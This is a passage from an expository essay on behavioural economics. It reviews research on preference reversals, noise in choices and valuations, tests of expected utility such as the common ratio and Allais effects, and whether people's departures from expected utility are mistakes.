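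In *The causes of preference reversal* (1990), Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found that neither idea accounts for most reversals. They used prices only to decide which of two bets a person would play, so nobody could gain by exaggerating them. They also had people choose between each bet and a sure sum. Suppose someone chooses the P bet but prices it at $4 and the $ bet at $6. If they take the $ bet over $5, and $5 over the P bet, their preferences are circular. If they take $5 over the $ bet, their $6 price was too high. Only about 10% of the reversals were circular. In nearly two-thirds, the only inconsistency was that the person had priced the $ bet too high.

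Tversky and colleagues explain this with what they call scale compatibility. Because a price is in dollars, people give the dollar amounts in a bet more weight when they price it than when they choose. The same idea also accounts for a reversal without gambling, in which people choose a smaller payment that comes soon but put a higher price on a larger one that comes later. However, saying that people overprice the $ bet assumes that their choices reflect what the bets are worth to them. The data would also fit the claim that their prices are right and their choices undervalue the $ bet.

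Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler drew a more radical conclusion in *Anomalies: Preference Reversals* (1990). They thought the evidence best fitted the view that people construct their values when someone asks about them. The alternatives they considered were that people report their values with some error, as they do their body temperature, or simply know them, as they know the multiplication table. Paul Slovic defended the view that values are constructed at length in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). One of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students described something similar when he said that his assessment of a $ bet on its own "changed because it wasn't being compared with something".

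On this view, people have no ranking of the two bets to measure, and each method produces its own answer. The experiments support this only for options that are close in value. The two bets in a pair paid about the same on average, and nobody has shown that people reverse their preference between a bet worth $4 and one worth $400.

The economists David Freeman, Yoram Halevy and Terri Kneeland (2019) drew the opposite lesson from a similar disagreement. They asked some people to choose between $3 for sure and an 80% chance of $4. Others saw the same choice as one row of a price list, a table of choices in which a single amount changes from row to row. When the choice was shown alone, 77% took the $3, but only 55% did in the list. The economists treated the single choice as the "gold standard", so they concluded that the list gives a biased measurement of preferences that people really have.

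People with stable preferences can give different answers in the two tasks for reasons other than sampling error, although both sides assume they would not.

### One value with two kinds of noise

O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, start from a person who has one fixed value, v, for a gamble. When this person chooses between the gamble and a sure amount y, some random noise shifts the value, and the person takes y if it is at least as high as the result. When the person states a value, a different random noise shifts it. If F_c and F_v are the distributions of the noise in choices and valuations, then

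chance of taking y = F_c(y − v)

chance of stating a value below y = F_v(y − v).

Both events suggest the person prefers the sure amount. But they are equally likely only if F_c and F_v have the same value at y − v, and there's no particular reason why comparing two things should be exactly as noisy as naming a price.

Suppose a gamble is worth 14 to someone, but their judgment of it varies with normally distributed noise, which has a standard deviation of 4 when they choose and 2 when they state a value. An offer of 12 is then half a standard deviation below 14 in choices and one standard deviation below it in valuations. So the person chooses a guaranteed 12 over the gamble 31% of the time but states a value below 12 only 16% of the time.

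| Sure amount | Takes it over the gamble | States a lower value for the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 2% |
| 12 | 31% | 16% |
| 14 | 50% | 50% |
| 16 | 69% | 84% |
| 18 | 84% | 98% |

The person's preference stays the same throughout, but an experimenter who offers only 12 will conclude that this person is more cautious when choosing than when valuing, and one who offers only 16 will conclude the opposite. The noise also makes one kind of reversal more common than the other. If the two kinds of noise are independent, the person will take 12 but state a value above it 26% of the time, and refuse 12 but state a value below it 11% of the time.

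Noise can account for much more than this if it only has to average zero. O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that one stable value can then produce any pair of percentages strictly between 0% and 100%. Take the same value of 14 and an offer of 15. In choices, let the noise be +2 with a chance of 20% and −0.5 with a chance of 80%. In valuations, let it be +2 with a chance of 80% and −8 with a chance of 20%. Both average zero. In choices, the person acts as if the gamble were worth 13.5 on 80% of occasions, and takes the 15 each time. In valuations, the person states a value of 16 on 80% of occasions, so the stated value is below 15 on only 20%. The general proof replaces 80% and 20% with any two percentages and adjusts the size of the negative noise to keep the average at zero.

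Stability therefore can't be tested without some restriction on the noise. O'Donoghue and colleagues assume the noise is symmetric, meaning it raises the value as often as it lowers it. If the offer is better than the gamble, the person will then take the offer at least half the time, and will state a value for the gamble that is below the offer at least half the time. If the offer is worse, they will do each at most half the time. So one person's two percentages must be on the same side of 50%, but they don't have to be close.

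### From one person to a group

Most experiments report percentages for a group, and a group's choices and valuations can favor opposite options even when no single member's do. Suppose half the members always choose the safer option but value it more highly 50% of the time, and the rest choose it 50% of the time and never value it more highly. Each person's responses are consistent with a stable preference, yet the group chooses the safer option 75% of the time and values it more highly 25% of the time. With symmetric noise and no other assumption, the two percentages for a group can differ by up to 50 points.

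If error rates differ between people, a hypothetical group with stable preferences can reproduce the most striking of the original results, the 39-point gap between the two kinds of reversal in Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment. In one such group, 20% of people truly prefer the P bet, choose it 80% of the time and give it the higher price half the time. The other 80% truly prefer the $ bet, choose it 56% of the time and give it the higher price 98% of the time. If each person's errors in the two tasks are independent, 42.5% of the answers will be reversals after choosing the P bet and 2.9% will be reversals after choosing the $ bet. The real figures were 42.5% and 3.1%. The 1971 error model couldn't represent such a group because it gave everyone the same error rates.

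But the invented group is odd because most of its members have a clear preference when they name prices and almost none when they choose. The real students didn't seem to choose at random. They rated the strength of each choice from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), and their choices of the P bet averaged 3.10 when they later reversed them and 3.06 when they didn't. So noise could explain the result, but only if people mistake it for a fairly strong preference.

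O'Donoghue and colleagues consider two further assumptions. One is that the noise doesn't depend on what a person prefers, which rules out mixtures like the invented group. The other is that preferences are spread symmetrically around their average. With both added, a group behaves like a single person, so its two percentages must lie on the same side of 50%.

### Testing 747 experiments

O'Donoghue and colleagues applied these limits to 323 earlier experiments. Nearly all came from research on preference reversals, and nine compared single choices with price lists. They also used 424 newer experiments by McGranaghan and colleagues, who had collected choices and valuations from the same people for a different purpose. In the table, "outside" means an experiment's two percentages fall outside what stable preferences allow. The figures in brackets are the shares of all experiments that fall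 outside by more than chance could explain.

| Result | 323 earlier experiments | 424 newer experiments |
|---|---|---|
| People favour the safer option more often in choices than in valuations | 72% | 80% |
| Outside, if noise is symmetric | 11% (3%) | 1% (0%) |
| Outside, if noise is also unrelated to preferences | 16% (9%) | 4% (0.5%) |
| Outside, if preferences are also symmetric | 45% (20%) | 23% (12%) |

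Even under the strongest assumptions, 80% of the earlier experiments and 88% of the newer ones are statistically compatible with stable preferences. Researchers have usually taken the most common finding, shown in the top row, as evidence against stability.

This is weaker support for stable preferences than it sounds. Even the strongest assumptions allow half of all possible pairs of percentages, so a pair picked at random would pass half the time. An experiment can also pass because it had too few subjects to show that its pair falls outside the allowed set.

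The newer experiments allow stricter tests because each person both made a choice and stated a value, and different people received different offers for the same gamble. The data form 84 groupings, each with one gamble, one valuation task, four or six offers, and about 815 people on average.

Testing several offers helps because one percentage can have more than one explanation. The person who takes a sure 12 31% of the time could have a value of 14 with a standard deviation of 4, or a value of 13 with a standard deviation of 2. An offer of 14 separates the two explanations, since the person would take it 50% of the time in the first case and 69% in the second. More noise makes the percentages rise more slowly as the offer improves, but it doesn't change the offer at which they reach 50%. If the person states values that average 14 but reaches 50% in choices at 13, the two tasks point to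 different values. A test that uses only the offer of 12 will miss this, because the stated values and the choices both imply that the person takes 12 less than half the time.

O'Donoghue and colleagues ran this comparison for whole groups, assuming that preferences and both kinds of noise follow normal distributions. They estimated the average value implied by people's choices and the average value people stated, then tested whether the two were equal. They rejected equality in 65 of the 84 groupings with one statistical method and in 69 with another, roughly 80% in both cases.

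The differences had no consistent direction. People looked more cautious in their choices than in their valuations in 54% of groupings by one method and 48% by the other. They tended to look more cautious in their choices when comparing a sure amount with a gamble that had two outcomes, and more cautious in their valuations when the gamble had three. There was no clear tendency when they compared two gambles with two outcomes each. So the old rule that people are more cautious when they choose may partly reflect which gambles and sure amounts experimenters happened to use.

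A test with fewer assumptions about distributions gave a mixed result. When the terms were less favourable to the safer option than the average valuation implied, 36% of people took it, and when they were more favourable, 64.5% did, so the two tasks clearly measure something in common. The choices are harder to explain among people whose own stated value was almost the same as the offer. Suppose a group values a gamble at 14 on average, and one member states a value of 12. Some of that shortfall is probably noise, so the member's true value is more likely to be around 13, and the member should usually prefer the gamble to an offer of 12. In the data, people in this position took the safer option 55% of the time.

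### What a rejection rules out

All these tests examine stability together with assumptions about noise and how people differ, so when a test fails, either stability or one of those assumptions could be wrong. In the newer data, the median valuation differs from the average by $2.77, which shouldn't happen if preferences and noise are symmetric.

A group with a skewed distribution of values can fail the strict test even if everyone's preferences are stable. Suppose 80% of people value a gamble at 16, 20% value it at 6, and all of them state their values without error. The average stated value is 14. In choices, though, a sure amount has to get close to 16 before half the group will take it. A test that assumes normal distributions will compare 14 with nearly 16 and treat the difference as a change in preferences between the tasks. With hundreds of people in a group, even a milder skew can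 make that difference statistically significant.

Lopsidedness probably doesn't explain everything, because some of the estimated differences are large. O'Donoghue and colleagues estimated how often people who stated the average value would take an offer equal to it. With stability and normal distributions, the figure should be 50%. In about half the groupings, weighted by size, the estimate was below 38% or above 62%.

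A real difference between the two values wouldn't show whether people construct their preferences or have fixed ones and report them through a biased procedure. O'Donoghue and colleagues assume that the noise averages zero in both tasks. If people have a fixed value but set prices by starting from the prize and adjusting too little, as Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed, the noise in their prices doesn't average zero and the test will fail. The same holds for the errors that Shubatt and Yang attribute to hard comparisons. Collins and James explain reversals by combining noise with the form of the question. Still, the change in the direction of the difference is hard to explain with any simple bias. Prices that stay too close to the prize should make valuations look less cautious than choices, but with three outcomes valuations tended to look more cautious.

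A cleaner test would give one person the same choice and the same valuation many times, so it wouldn't need any assumption about how people differ. O'Donoghue and colleagues point out that experiments almost never do this. Lichtenstein and Slovic came close with the student who chose the P bet three times and asked for more for the $ bet three times. If he had a stable preference, and the noise was symmetric and independent each time, the chance of this was at most one in eight. Even that figure overstates the evidence, because the experimenter reminded him of his earlier answers before the last round. But if someone repeated this pattern ten times without reminders, the chance under the same assumptions would be less than one in a thousand.

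## Tests of expected utility when choices are noisy

When people choose one bet and put a higher price on another, it is the weak claim that is in doubt. The strong claim, that people rank gambles by expected utility, has its own tests, and noise complicates those too. Economists have argued most about the common ratio effect, in which people prefer a sure prize to a gamble but switch to the riskier option when both chances of winning are cut by the same factor. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published the standard version in 1979, with two choices:

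- A, $3,000 for certain, or B, an 80% chance of $4,000.
- C, a 25% chance of $3,000, or D, a 20% chance of $4,000.

In *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) report that 80% of people chose A over B and 65% chose D over C.

The independence axiom rules this pattern out, so no utilities allow someone to prefer both A to B and D to C. C is the same as a one-in-four chance of getting A, and D is the same as a one-in-four chance of playing B. Both gambles can be treated as starting with a draw. Three times in four, the draw ends the game with nothing, whatever the person chose. Otherwise the person faces the original choice between A and B, so anyone who prefers A should pick C. If $0 has utility 0, preferring A to B means that u($3,000) > 0.8 × u($4,000). Multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives 0.25 × u($3,000) > 0.2 × u($4,000),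 which is a preference for C over D.

### How noise can imitate the effect

This reasoning assumes that people always choose what they prefer. Suppose instead that someone follows expected utility but values each gamble with some random error, as in the random utility model. Suppose also that they prefer A to B with d/s = 1, meaning the difference in utility equals the size of the noise. By the logistic formula, they choose A 73% of the time. Dividing the chances of winning by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, but the noise stays the same size. Now d/s = 0.25, and they choose C only 56% of the time.

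If the errors in the two choices are independent, this person picks A and D 0.73 × 0.44 = 32% of the time, and B and C 0.27 × 0.56 = 15% of the time. An experimenter who gave both choices to a thousand such people would find about twice as many reversals in Kahneman and Tversky's direction as in the other, even though everyone followed expected utility apart from the noise. The bias reverses for someone who prefers B by the same margin. That person chooses A 27% of the time and C 44%, which looks like a reverse common ratio effect. An experimenter can therefore produce either result by making the sure amount larger or smaller. Graham Loomes warned about this problem in 2005.

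In the random expected utility model, which Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer published in 2006, the noise is instead in the utilities of the prizes. These vary from one occasion to the next, but the person applies the expected utility rule correctly every time. Let $4,000 have utility 1, and suppose that $3,000 has utility 0.85 on 73% of occasions and 0.75 on the rest. At 0.85 the person prefers A to B, because 0.85 is more than 0.8, and C to D, because 0.25 × 0.85 is more than 0.2. At 0.75 both preferences reverse. The person therefore chooses the safer option 73% of the time in both pairs. The two percentages are equal however the utilities vary, so any gap between them counts against the model.

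| Expected-utility chooser | Chooses A over B | Chooses C over D |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added to each gamble's value | 73% | 56% |
| Noise in the utilities of the prizes | 73% | 73% |

Echenique and Tserenjigmid think random expected utility is the right version of the theory for noisy choices, because the ranking that additive noise produces on any one occasion almost never obeys the independence axiom. In their example, $10 has utility 8 and $30 has utility 12, and the noise added to each gamble's utility lies between −1 and 1. A 90% chance of $30 has an expected utility of 10.8, which is 2.8 more than $10 for certain, so the noise can never reverse the ranking. But when both chances are cut to a quarter of their size, the gap shrinks to 0.7, and the person chooses the gamble on $10 21% of the time. With the same noise, this person would also choose a 1% chance of $10 over a 2% chance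 of $10 about 46% of the time, which hardly anyone would do.

Some evidence favours additive noise, though. As Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues point out in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, psychologists have found for more than a century that people make more errors when two things are harder to tell apart. Random expected utility doesn't capture this when the chances shrink, because it implies that people are as decisive about one-in-a-thousand chances as about certainties. Real choices probably contain both kinds of noise, in unknown proportions, so a good test of expected utility shouldn't depend on the kind of noise.

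### Valuations in place of choices

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid the problem by asking 900 people online to value gambles. One question might ask what sum for certain is as good as an 80% chance of $30. The paired question cuts both chances to a fifth and asks what sum at a 20% chance is as good as a 16% chance of $30. Someone who follows expected utility should give the same sum both times, while someone with the preferences Kahneman and Tversky described should give a larger sum the second time. The second answer may be noisier, but if the noise averages zero in both, the average gap between the answers is still zero for anyone who follows expected utility. McGranaghan and colleagues found no systematic common ratio preference.

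The appendix to an earlier version of the paper, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2022), gives the details. The experiment used five chances of winning $30, from 10% to 90%, and reduced each to 20%, 40% or 60% of its size, giving 15 combinations. In 12 of them, the average answer was lower for the second question than for the first, the opposite of the common ratio effect. The average changes ran from a fall of $2.05 to a rise of $1.00. Prospect theory, fitted to the participants' answers to the first question, predicted rises of about $3 to $9. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues object that failing to find evidence for the effect isn't evidence that it doesn't exist. But each average comes from about 300 people, so a prediction error this large is evidence against prospect theory's account of how people answer these questions.

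The results are less uniform when one counts people instead of averaging dollars. Significantly more people lowered their answer than raised it in six of the 15 combinations, significantly more raised it in one, and the other eight showed no significant difference. The one where more people raised it, by 140 to 104, was an 80% chance cut to a fifth, the combination closest to Kahneman and Tversky's problem. A second set of questions fixed the smaller prize and asked the same participants how large the riskier one would have to be. There, the common ratio pattern was significantly more frequent than its reverse in four combinations and significantly less frequent in five. At the odds closest to the original problem, 174 people showed the pattern and 79 showed the reverse. So the valuations do show the effect, but only in one region. They also aren't a very stable measure of individuals, since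 the correlation between people's gaps in the two sets of questions never exceeded about 0.3.

To explain why earlier experiments had found the effect so often, McGranaghan and colleagues also gave the same people paired choices. Someone whose choices have no noise might prefer any sure sum above $20 to an 80% chance of $30, and a 20% chance of any sum above $22 to a 16% chance of $30. This person shows the effect only if the smaller prize is between $20 and $22, so a prize $3 above the midpoint and a prize $3 below it both produce consistent choices. In the data, though, it mattered whether the prize was above or below people's own valuations, as additive noise predicts. Some mixture of noiseless preferences might produce this pattern, but its distribution would have to be unusual.

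Tests that compare average valuations need their own assumptions about noise. They work if the noise averages zero in dollars, but noise that averages zero in utility usually doesn't average zero in dollars. Suppose a person's utility for money is its square root. A 50% chance of $100 has a utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5, the same as $25 for certain. If noise raises or lowers that utility by 1, with equal chances, the person answers $36 or $16, for an average of $26. Suppose both chances are then cut to a quarter, so the person states the sum that would make a 25% chance of receiving it as good as a 12.5% chance of $100. Without noise, the answer would still be $25. The gamble now has a utility of 1.25, which the same noise changes to 2.25 or 0.25. Dividing by the 25% chance gives a utility of 9 or 1 for the stated sum, so the person answers $81 or $1, for an average of $41. The average rises by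 $15 even though the person follows expected utility and the noise in utility averages zero.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that, with the right noise and the right curve, an expected-utility chooser could produce any pair of positive averages. This is a sound objection to the method, but it does little to explain why McGranaghan and colleagues did not find a common ratio effect in 2024. Economists usually assume that people are averse to risk and that noise is the same size in both questions. Under those assumptions, the bias makes the effect look larger, as it does in the example, so it should have made the effect easier to find.

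Counting how many people raise their answer avoids the problem of the curve. In the example, the second answer is higher exactly half the time if the two errors are independent, but the count can go wrong if they are linked. Suppose a gamble is worth $20, and a person is equally likely to answer $19 and then $20, $20 and then $21, or $21 and then $19. Each answer on its own is spread evenly around $20, yet the second is higher two times in three. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that such links can produce any share of higher second answers. The link is peculiar, though, and the proof doesn't establish that the count actually misled.

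### Counting majorities

Echenique and Tserenjigmid prefer to keep the same choices but compare them differently. In the first example, additive noise lowered the person's percentage from 73% to 56%, but it couldn't take C below 50%, because the better option is still chosen more often when the noise is equally likely to favour either one. They therefore reject expected utility only when a majority takes the safer option in one pair and a majority takes the riskier option in the other. This test also works for random expected utility, which predicts equal percentages. It can fail if the noise favours one option more often than the other.

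*How common is the common-ratio effect?* (2023), by Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, collects 143 experiments with 14,909 observations. It reports the effect in 59% of the experiments, no effect in 30% and the reverse in 10.5%. Under the majority test, Echenique and Tserenjigmid find the effect in 41% of the same experiments and the reverse in 7%. They find each in 10% of the paired choices that McGranaghan and colleagues collected.

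Most of these experiments, however, asked each of many people only once, and, as with choices and valuations, a group's majority choice can reverse even when no member's does. Suppose 70% of a group prefer A with d/s = 2, and the rest prefer B so strongly that they always choose B and D. The people who prefer A choose it 88% of the time, so A gets 62% of the whole group's choices. After the chances are cut to a quarter, the same people choose C 62% of the time, so C gets only 44% of the group's choices. The majority test rejects expected utility for this group, although everyone in it follows expected utility with ordinary additive noise.

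Kahneman and Tversky's result is harder to explain this way. If the noise is logistic and stays the same size, any group in which 80% choose A must have at least 56% choosing C, however its members' preferences differ. Only 35% chose C. If we assume only that each person chooses their preferred option at least half the time, C's share could be as low as 30%. If the noise must also affect everyone at least as much in the second pair as in the first, the minimum is 40%, and chance could explain why the observed share was lower. Expected utility can therefore be reconciled with the most famous example against it, but only if the noise is much stranger than logistic noise.

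Such permissive limits can fail to reject expected utility even when it is false. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated someone who follows prospect theory, choosing first between $12 for certain and a 50% chance of $30, then between a 20% chance of $12 and a 10% chance of $30. In each of 10,000 runs, the simulated person made each choice 100 times with noise. The permissive limits detected the violation in three runs, while the majority test detected it in 9,727. A study whose percentages fall within those limits therefore gives almost no support to expected utility.

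They offer a related explanation for the low 10% figure in the newer data, where the odds and prizes covered a much wider range than usual. A person who follows prospect theory reverses only if the sure amount is fairly close to what the gamble is worth, since otherwise one option is clearly better in both pairs. A simulated person reversed in only 383 of 3,645 combinations of prizes and chances (10.5%), and in all of those the sure amount was within 20% of the gamble's average payout. Prospect theory can therefore explain why the effect was rare, but not why the opposite reversal was equally common in the real data, because the simulated person never reversed in that direction.

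### What response times add

Noise that only has to average zero can explain almost any pair of percentages, as O'Donoghue and colleagues proved. Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer found a way round this in *Time Will Tell* (2021), by measuring how long people take to choose. Suppose one person chooses between x and y many times. Let p(x) be the share of choices that go to x, and let F_x(t) be the share of those choices that the person makes within t seconds. The method concludes that the person prefers x if, for every t,

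p(x) × F_x(t) − p(y) × F_y(t) ≥ 0,

and the difference is above zero for at least some t. In other words, wherever one stops the clock, x is level or ahead. The reasoning has four steps.

1. On each occasion the person compares two noisy values and takes the option that seems better. The momentary gap between them is the true difference in utility plus noise that averages zero.
2. People choose faster when the gap is larger. The choices made within two seconds, for example, are the ones in which the gap exceeded some size. The researcher doesn't need to know what size.
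3. If x is level or ahead at every time limit, then gaps above any given size favour x at least as often as they favour y.
4. The average gap must then favour x. Because the noise averages zero, the average gap is the true difference in utility, so x has the higher utility.

Suppose x seems better by 1 on 60% of occasions and y seems better by 3 on the other 40%. The average advantage of x is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the person prefers y, but a majority test would pick x. A gap of 3 makes the decision easy, so the person chooses y quickly on those occasions, and y leads at first although x is ahead by the end. Because neither option leads throughout, the method that uses response times is inconclusive and avoids the majority test's mistake.

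The method therefore still works when the noise is lopsided or larger in one pair of gambles than in the other. It also analyzes each person separately, so differences between people can't distort the result. But it assumes that people choose faster when their preference is stronger. Someone who habitually takes any sure amount without weighing it against the gamble would choose fast and seem to have a strong preference for certainty.

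Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to the common ratio effect with 115 students in Zurich, none of whom studied economics or psychology. Each student saw 18 pairs of lotteries and chose from each pair 11 times, with other pairs in between, then received the outcome of one randomly chosen decision. In the pairs that tested expected utility, students made the same choice all 11 times in only 42% of cases. The table covers the 94 to 97 students per problem for whom the method produced a result on both pairs.

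| Lotteries, in Swiss francs | Prefer the riskier option when the other is certain | Prefer the riskier option after both chances are cut |
|---|---|---|
| 16 for certain or 21 at 80%; then 16 at 25% or 21 at 20% | 9% | 61% |
| 19 for certain or 27 at 72%; then 19 at 25% or 27 at 18% | 12% | 65% |
| 11 for certain or 14 at 85%; then 11 at 20% or 14 at 17% | 14% | 52% |

Under expected utility, the two figures in each row should be the same. Counting the option each student chose most often gives a similar result. The riskier option was the more frequent choice for 16% or 17% of students when the other option was certain, and for 50% to 63% after the cut. So lopsided noise doesn't seem to have distorted the result of the majority test here.

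Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that no model of noise could explain these preferences while keeping expected utility. That would be true if they had seen every student choose an unlimited number of times, but with 11 choices, luck can also produce a verdict. If a student tossed a coin for every choice and answered at random speeds, one option would be level or ahead throughout about 45% of the time, and the method would count that as a preference. The method gave a verdict in 86% of the pairs without a sure option. If everyone with a real preference always got a verdict, only about a quarter of the students could have been tossing coins. Luck would then explain about 7 percentage points of gaps that range from 37 to 54 points. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that many of these students preferred the certain amount in one pair and the riskier lottery in the other.

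The method also gives reason to question tests that require symmetric noise. If noise were symmetric, the method would always reach a verdict given enough data, but it reached none in about 10% of cases here and in 23% to 43% of cases in three other datasets. Small samples can also cause some of these failures, so the figures cast doubt on symmetry without disproving it.

### How the effect depends on the odds

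The odds each experiment used help explain most of the disagreement about results. The Zurich problems all started from a high chance of winning and cut it to a quarter or a fifth. These odds are close to Kahneman and Tversky's, and to the one combination where even the 2024 valuations showed the effect in both sets of questions.

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, studied this directly with 2,102 people and 20 combinations of odds. They again relied mainly on valuations, asking how large the riskier prize would have to be to make the two options equally attractive. The common ratio effect was larger when they cut the chances of winning more, and it disappeared for the two mildest cuts. Paired choices showed the same pattern with more noise. This is stronger evidence for the effect than the 2024 experiment found, perhaps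 partly because valuations had also shown the effect more often in that experiment.

The older experiments fit the same pattern. McGranaghan and colleagues measured the effect as the share of people choosing A minus the share choosing C. This gap averaged 30 percentage points in the third of the 143 experiments that used Kahneman and Tversky's odds, and 19 points in the rest. The best-known figures in the literature therefore come from odds at which the effect is unusually large. The gaps also include the effect of additive noise, so they overstate how far preferences depart from the rule.

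Results from Allais's problem with 100 tickets depend even more on the odds. In 34 experiments with his odds, the safer option's share fell by an average of 17 points between the first choice and the second. In 47 experiments with other odds, it rose by 3 points. People seem to give extra weight to certainty in one version of the problem and do the opposite in another.

Expected utility still doesn't describe people well where the common ratio effect fades. Suppose someone compares $27 for certain with a 90% chance of a larger prize, and says the prize would have to be $35 to make the two equally good. The gamble is then replaced with a mixture that pays $27 nine times in ten and otherwise lets the person play the original gamble. The independence axiom implies that the prize should still have to be $35. The 2026 experiment tested this using valuations, the method that had seemed to support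 expected utility in 2024. On average, participants accepted a smaller prize, so they found the mixture more attractive than the axiom allows. The attraction was strongest when the chance of winning was low or the mixture contained little of the gamble.

The strong claim is therefore false as a general description of how people rank gambles. It may still be a fair approximation for some choices, such as those between two gambles whose chances differ only moderately from those in an earlier choice. It is less clear what should replace it. Across much of the range, the 2026 results showed a modest common ratio effect combined with a reversed Allais effect and a liking for mixtures, which contradicts the usual versions of prospect theory as well as expected utility. Even that combination described only 15% of the individual results, the largest share for any of the 27 possible patterns. McGranaghan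 and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in valuations to noise. An analyst who corrected everybody's answers with a single alternative formula would probably still get many people's utilities wrong.

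## Whether departures from expected utility are mistakes

Correcting people's answers makes sense only if the answers don't reflect what they want. Suppose Jill wants to win as much as possible on average, but always treats a 90% chance as if it were 75%. She thinks a 90% chance of $30 is worth $22.50, so she takes $25 for certain, although the gamble pays $27 on average. Marianne understands the odds and takes the $25 because she would hate to end up with nothing. Both would make the same choice again tomorrow, but only Marianne's choice fits what she wants.

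A systematic departure from expected utility can therefore be a measurement problem, even though averaging will not remove it. The strong claim is false of Jill's choices but true of the preferences behind them. If Marianne breaks the independence axiom because she fears ending up with nothing, the claim is false of both her choices and her preferences. A health service would have reason to correct the utility it measured with a standard gamble if the patient had misjudged the odds, but not if the patient dreaded gambling with their life.

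### Why choices alone can't separate wants from errors

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed how hard it is to tell such people apart in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). An observer sees only an agent's actions, which they treat as the product of two parts: a reward function, which describes what the agent wants, and a planner, the procedure that turns those wants into actions.

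Suppose someone always takes a sure $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000, and chooses just as cautiously everywhere else. At least three explanations fit:

- The person wants safe options and chooses perfectly.
- The person wants risky options and always picks the one they want least.
- The person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule of taking the safer option.

All three predict the same actions in every situation, so watching the person for longer doesn't help.

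Preferring the simplest explanation probably won't rule out the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses an explanation. A programmer can turn the perfect chooser into the perverse one by putting a minus sign in front of the wants and another in front of the planner, which adds almost nothing to the length. The fixed rule needs only a program that produces the behaviour. Every explanation that predicts the behaviour already contains such a program, so none can be much shorter. A realistic account of Jill must also specify which parts of her behaviour are errors, so it will probably be longer than the absurd ones.

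This result proves that an observer needs some assumption about how people's wants differ from their errors, and that neither observing behaviour nor favouring simple explanations supplies one. Experiments on mistakes supply such assumptions, some more plausible than others. The result doesn't prove that people have no preferences, or that nobody can discover them.

### Giving people a second look

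One assumption is that people's choices reflect their preferences better after they have seen what is wrong with those choices. The statistician Leonard Savage, a defender of expected utility, applied this assumption to himself. When Allais showed him the problem, he chose as most people do, but then he looked at the tickets again. In each choice, 66 of the 100 tickets pay the same whichever option a person takes. On the other 34, a person chooses both times between $2,400 on every ticket and $2,500 on 33 tickets with nothing on the last. Savage concluded that he had no reason to choose differently in the two cases, so he reversed his second choice and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

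Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether this argument persuades other people in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974). They had people make choices like Allais's, read arguments for and against the axiom, and then choose again. Violations of the axiom persisted. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, mention that Humphrey and Kruse found the same in 2024. Someone who keeps a choice after reading Savage's argument may really want it, or may not have understood the argument.

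Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people which rules they wanted to follow before showing them any violations. The six rules included transitivity and independence. They also included first-order stochastic dominance, which requires people to take one lottery over another if, for any given amount, it gives them better odds of winning more, and independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires someone who picks A from A, B and C to pick A when only A and B are available. The experimenters explained the rules with coloured circles and used real money to encourage honest answers. If someone adopted transitivity, then chose A over B and B over C, the experimenters could apply the rule and choose A over C on their behalf.

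People adopted the rules about 85% of the time. They then chose between lotteries, and those who had adopted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. When the experimenters showed people where they had broken a rule they had adopted, they changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases and gave up the rule in 13%. In just over a third, they kept both the rule and the choices that broke it.

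People may revise a choice because they think the experimenter wants them to. This could have happened in Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviews about preference reversals, where the interviewer pressed people to reconsider. When people's choices broke a rule they had adopted, Nielsen and Rehbeck let them change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing, with no default. They also offered reversed versions of the rules, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer C to A". People adopted these only about 10% of the time, so they weren't agreeing to everything. When their choices broke a reversed rule they had adopted, they were also more likely to give up the rule.

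The results differ greatly between rules, which the combined figures don't show. Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the data rule by rule and found that people revised their choices more often to fit the real rule than a reversed one for both transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. A new online experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for irrelevant alternatives, though with smaller effects. The reanalysis found no reliable difference for the independence axiom, which is the rule at stake in Allais's problem.

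That isn't good evidence that people break independence on purpose, because the reanalysis found no reliable difference for dominance either. Hardly anyone could want a lottery with worse odds and no better prizes, so violations of dominance are almost certainly mistakes. The method still failed to detect them. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognise a violation when the rule is complicated, even when someone points it out.

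When people revise their choices to fit a rule, it is also hard to tell whether they have recognized a mistake or are deferring. In a separate online experiment on independence, Nielsen and Rehbeck found that people with lower scores on a short reasoning test were more likely to revise their choices to fit the rule. These people may have had more mistakes to correct, or they may have trusted their own judgment less. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes experiments that present rules beforehand and experiments that confront people with arguments as both involving some "education" or "preaching".

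### Doubt about one's own valuations

People can also say how far they trust their own answers, without anyone arguing with them. In *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023), Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber asked people what a gamble was worth to them, then how certain they were that its value to them was close to that answer. They call the doubt people express "cognitive uncertainty".

People with more doubt gave flatter answers, meaning that their valuations rose less as the chance of winning rose. Enke and Graeber explain this with a model in which people start from some middling default and move only part of the way towards the value they would give if they could think the problem through:

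stated value = λ × true value + (1 − λ) × default.

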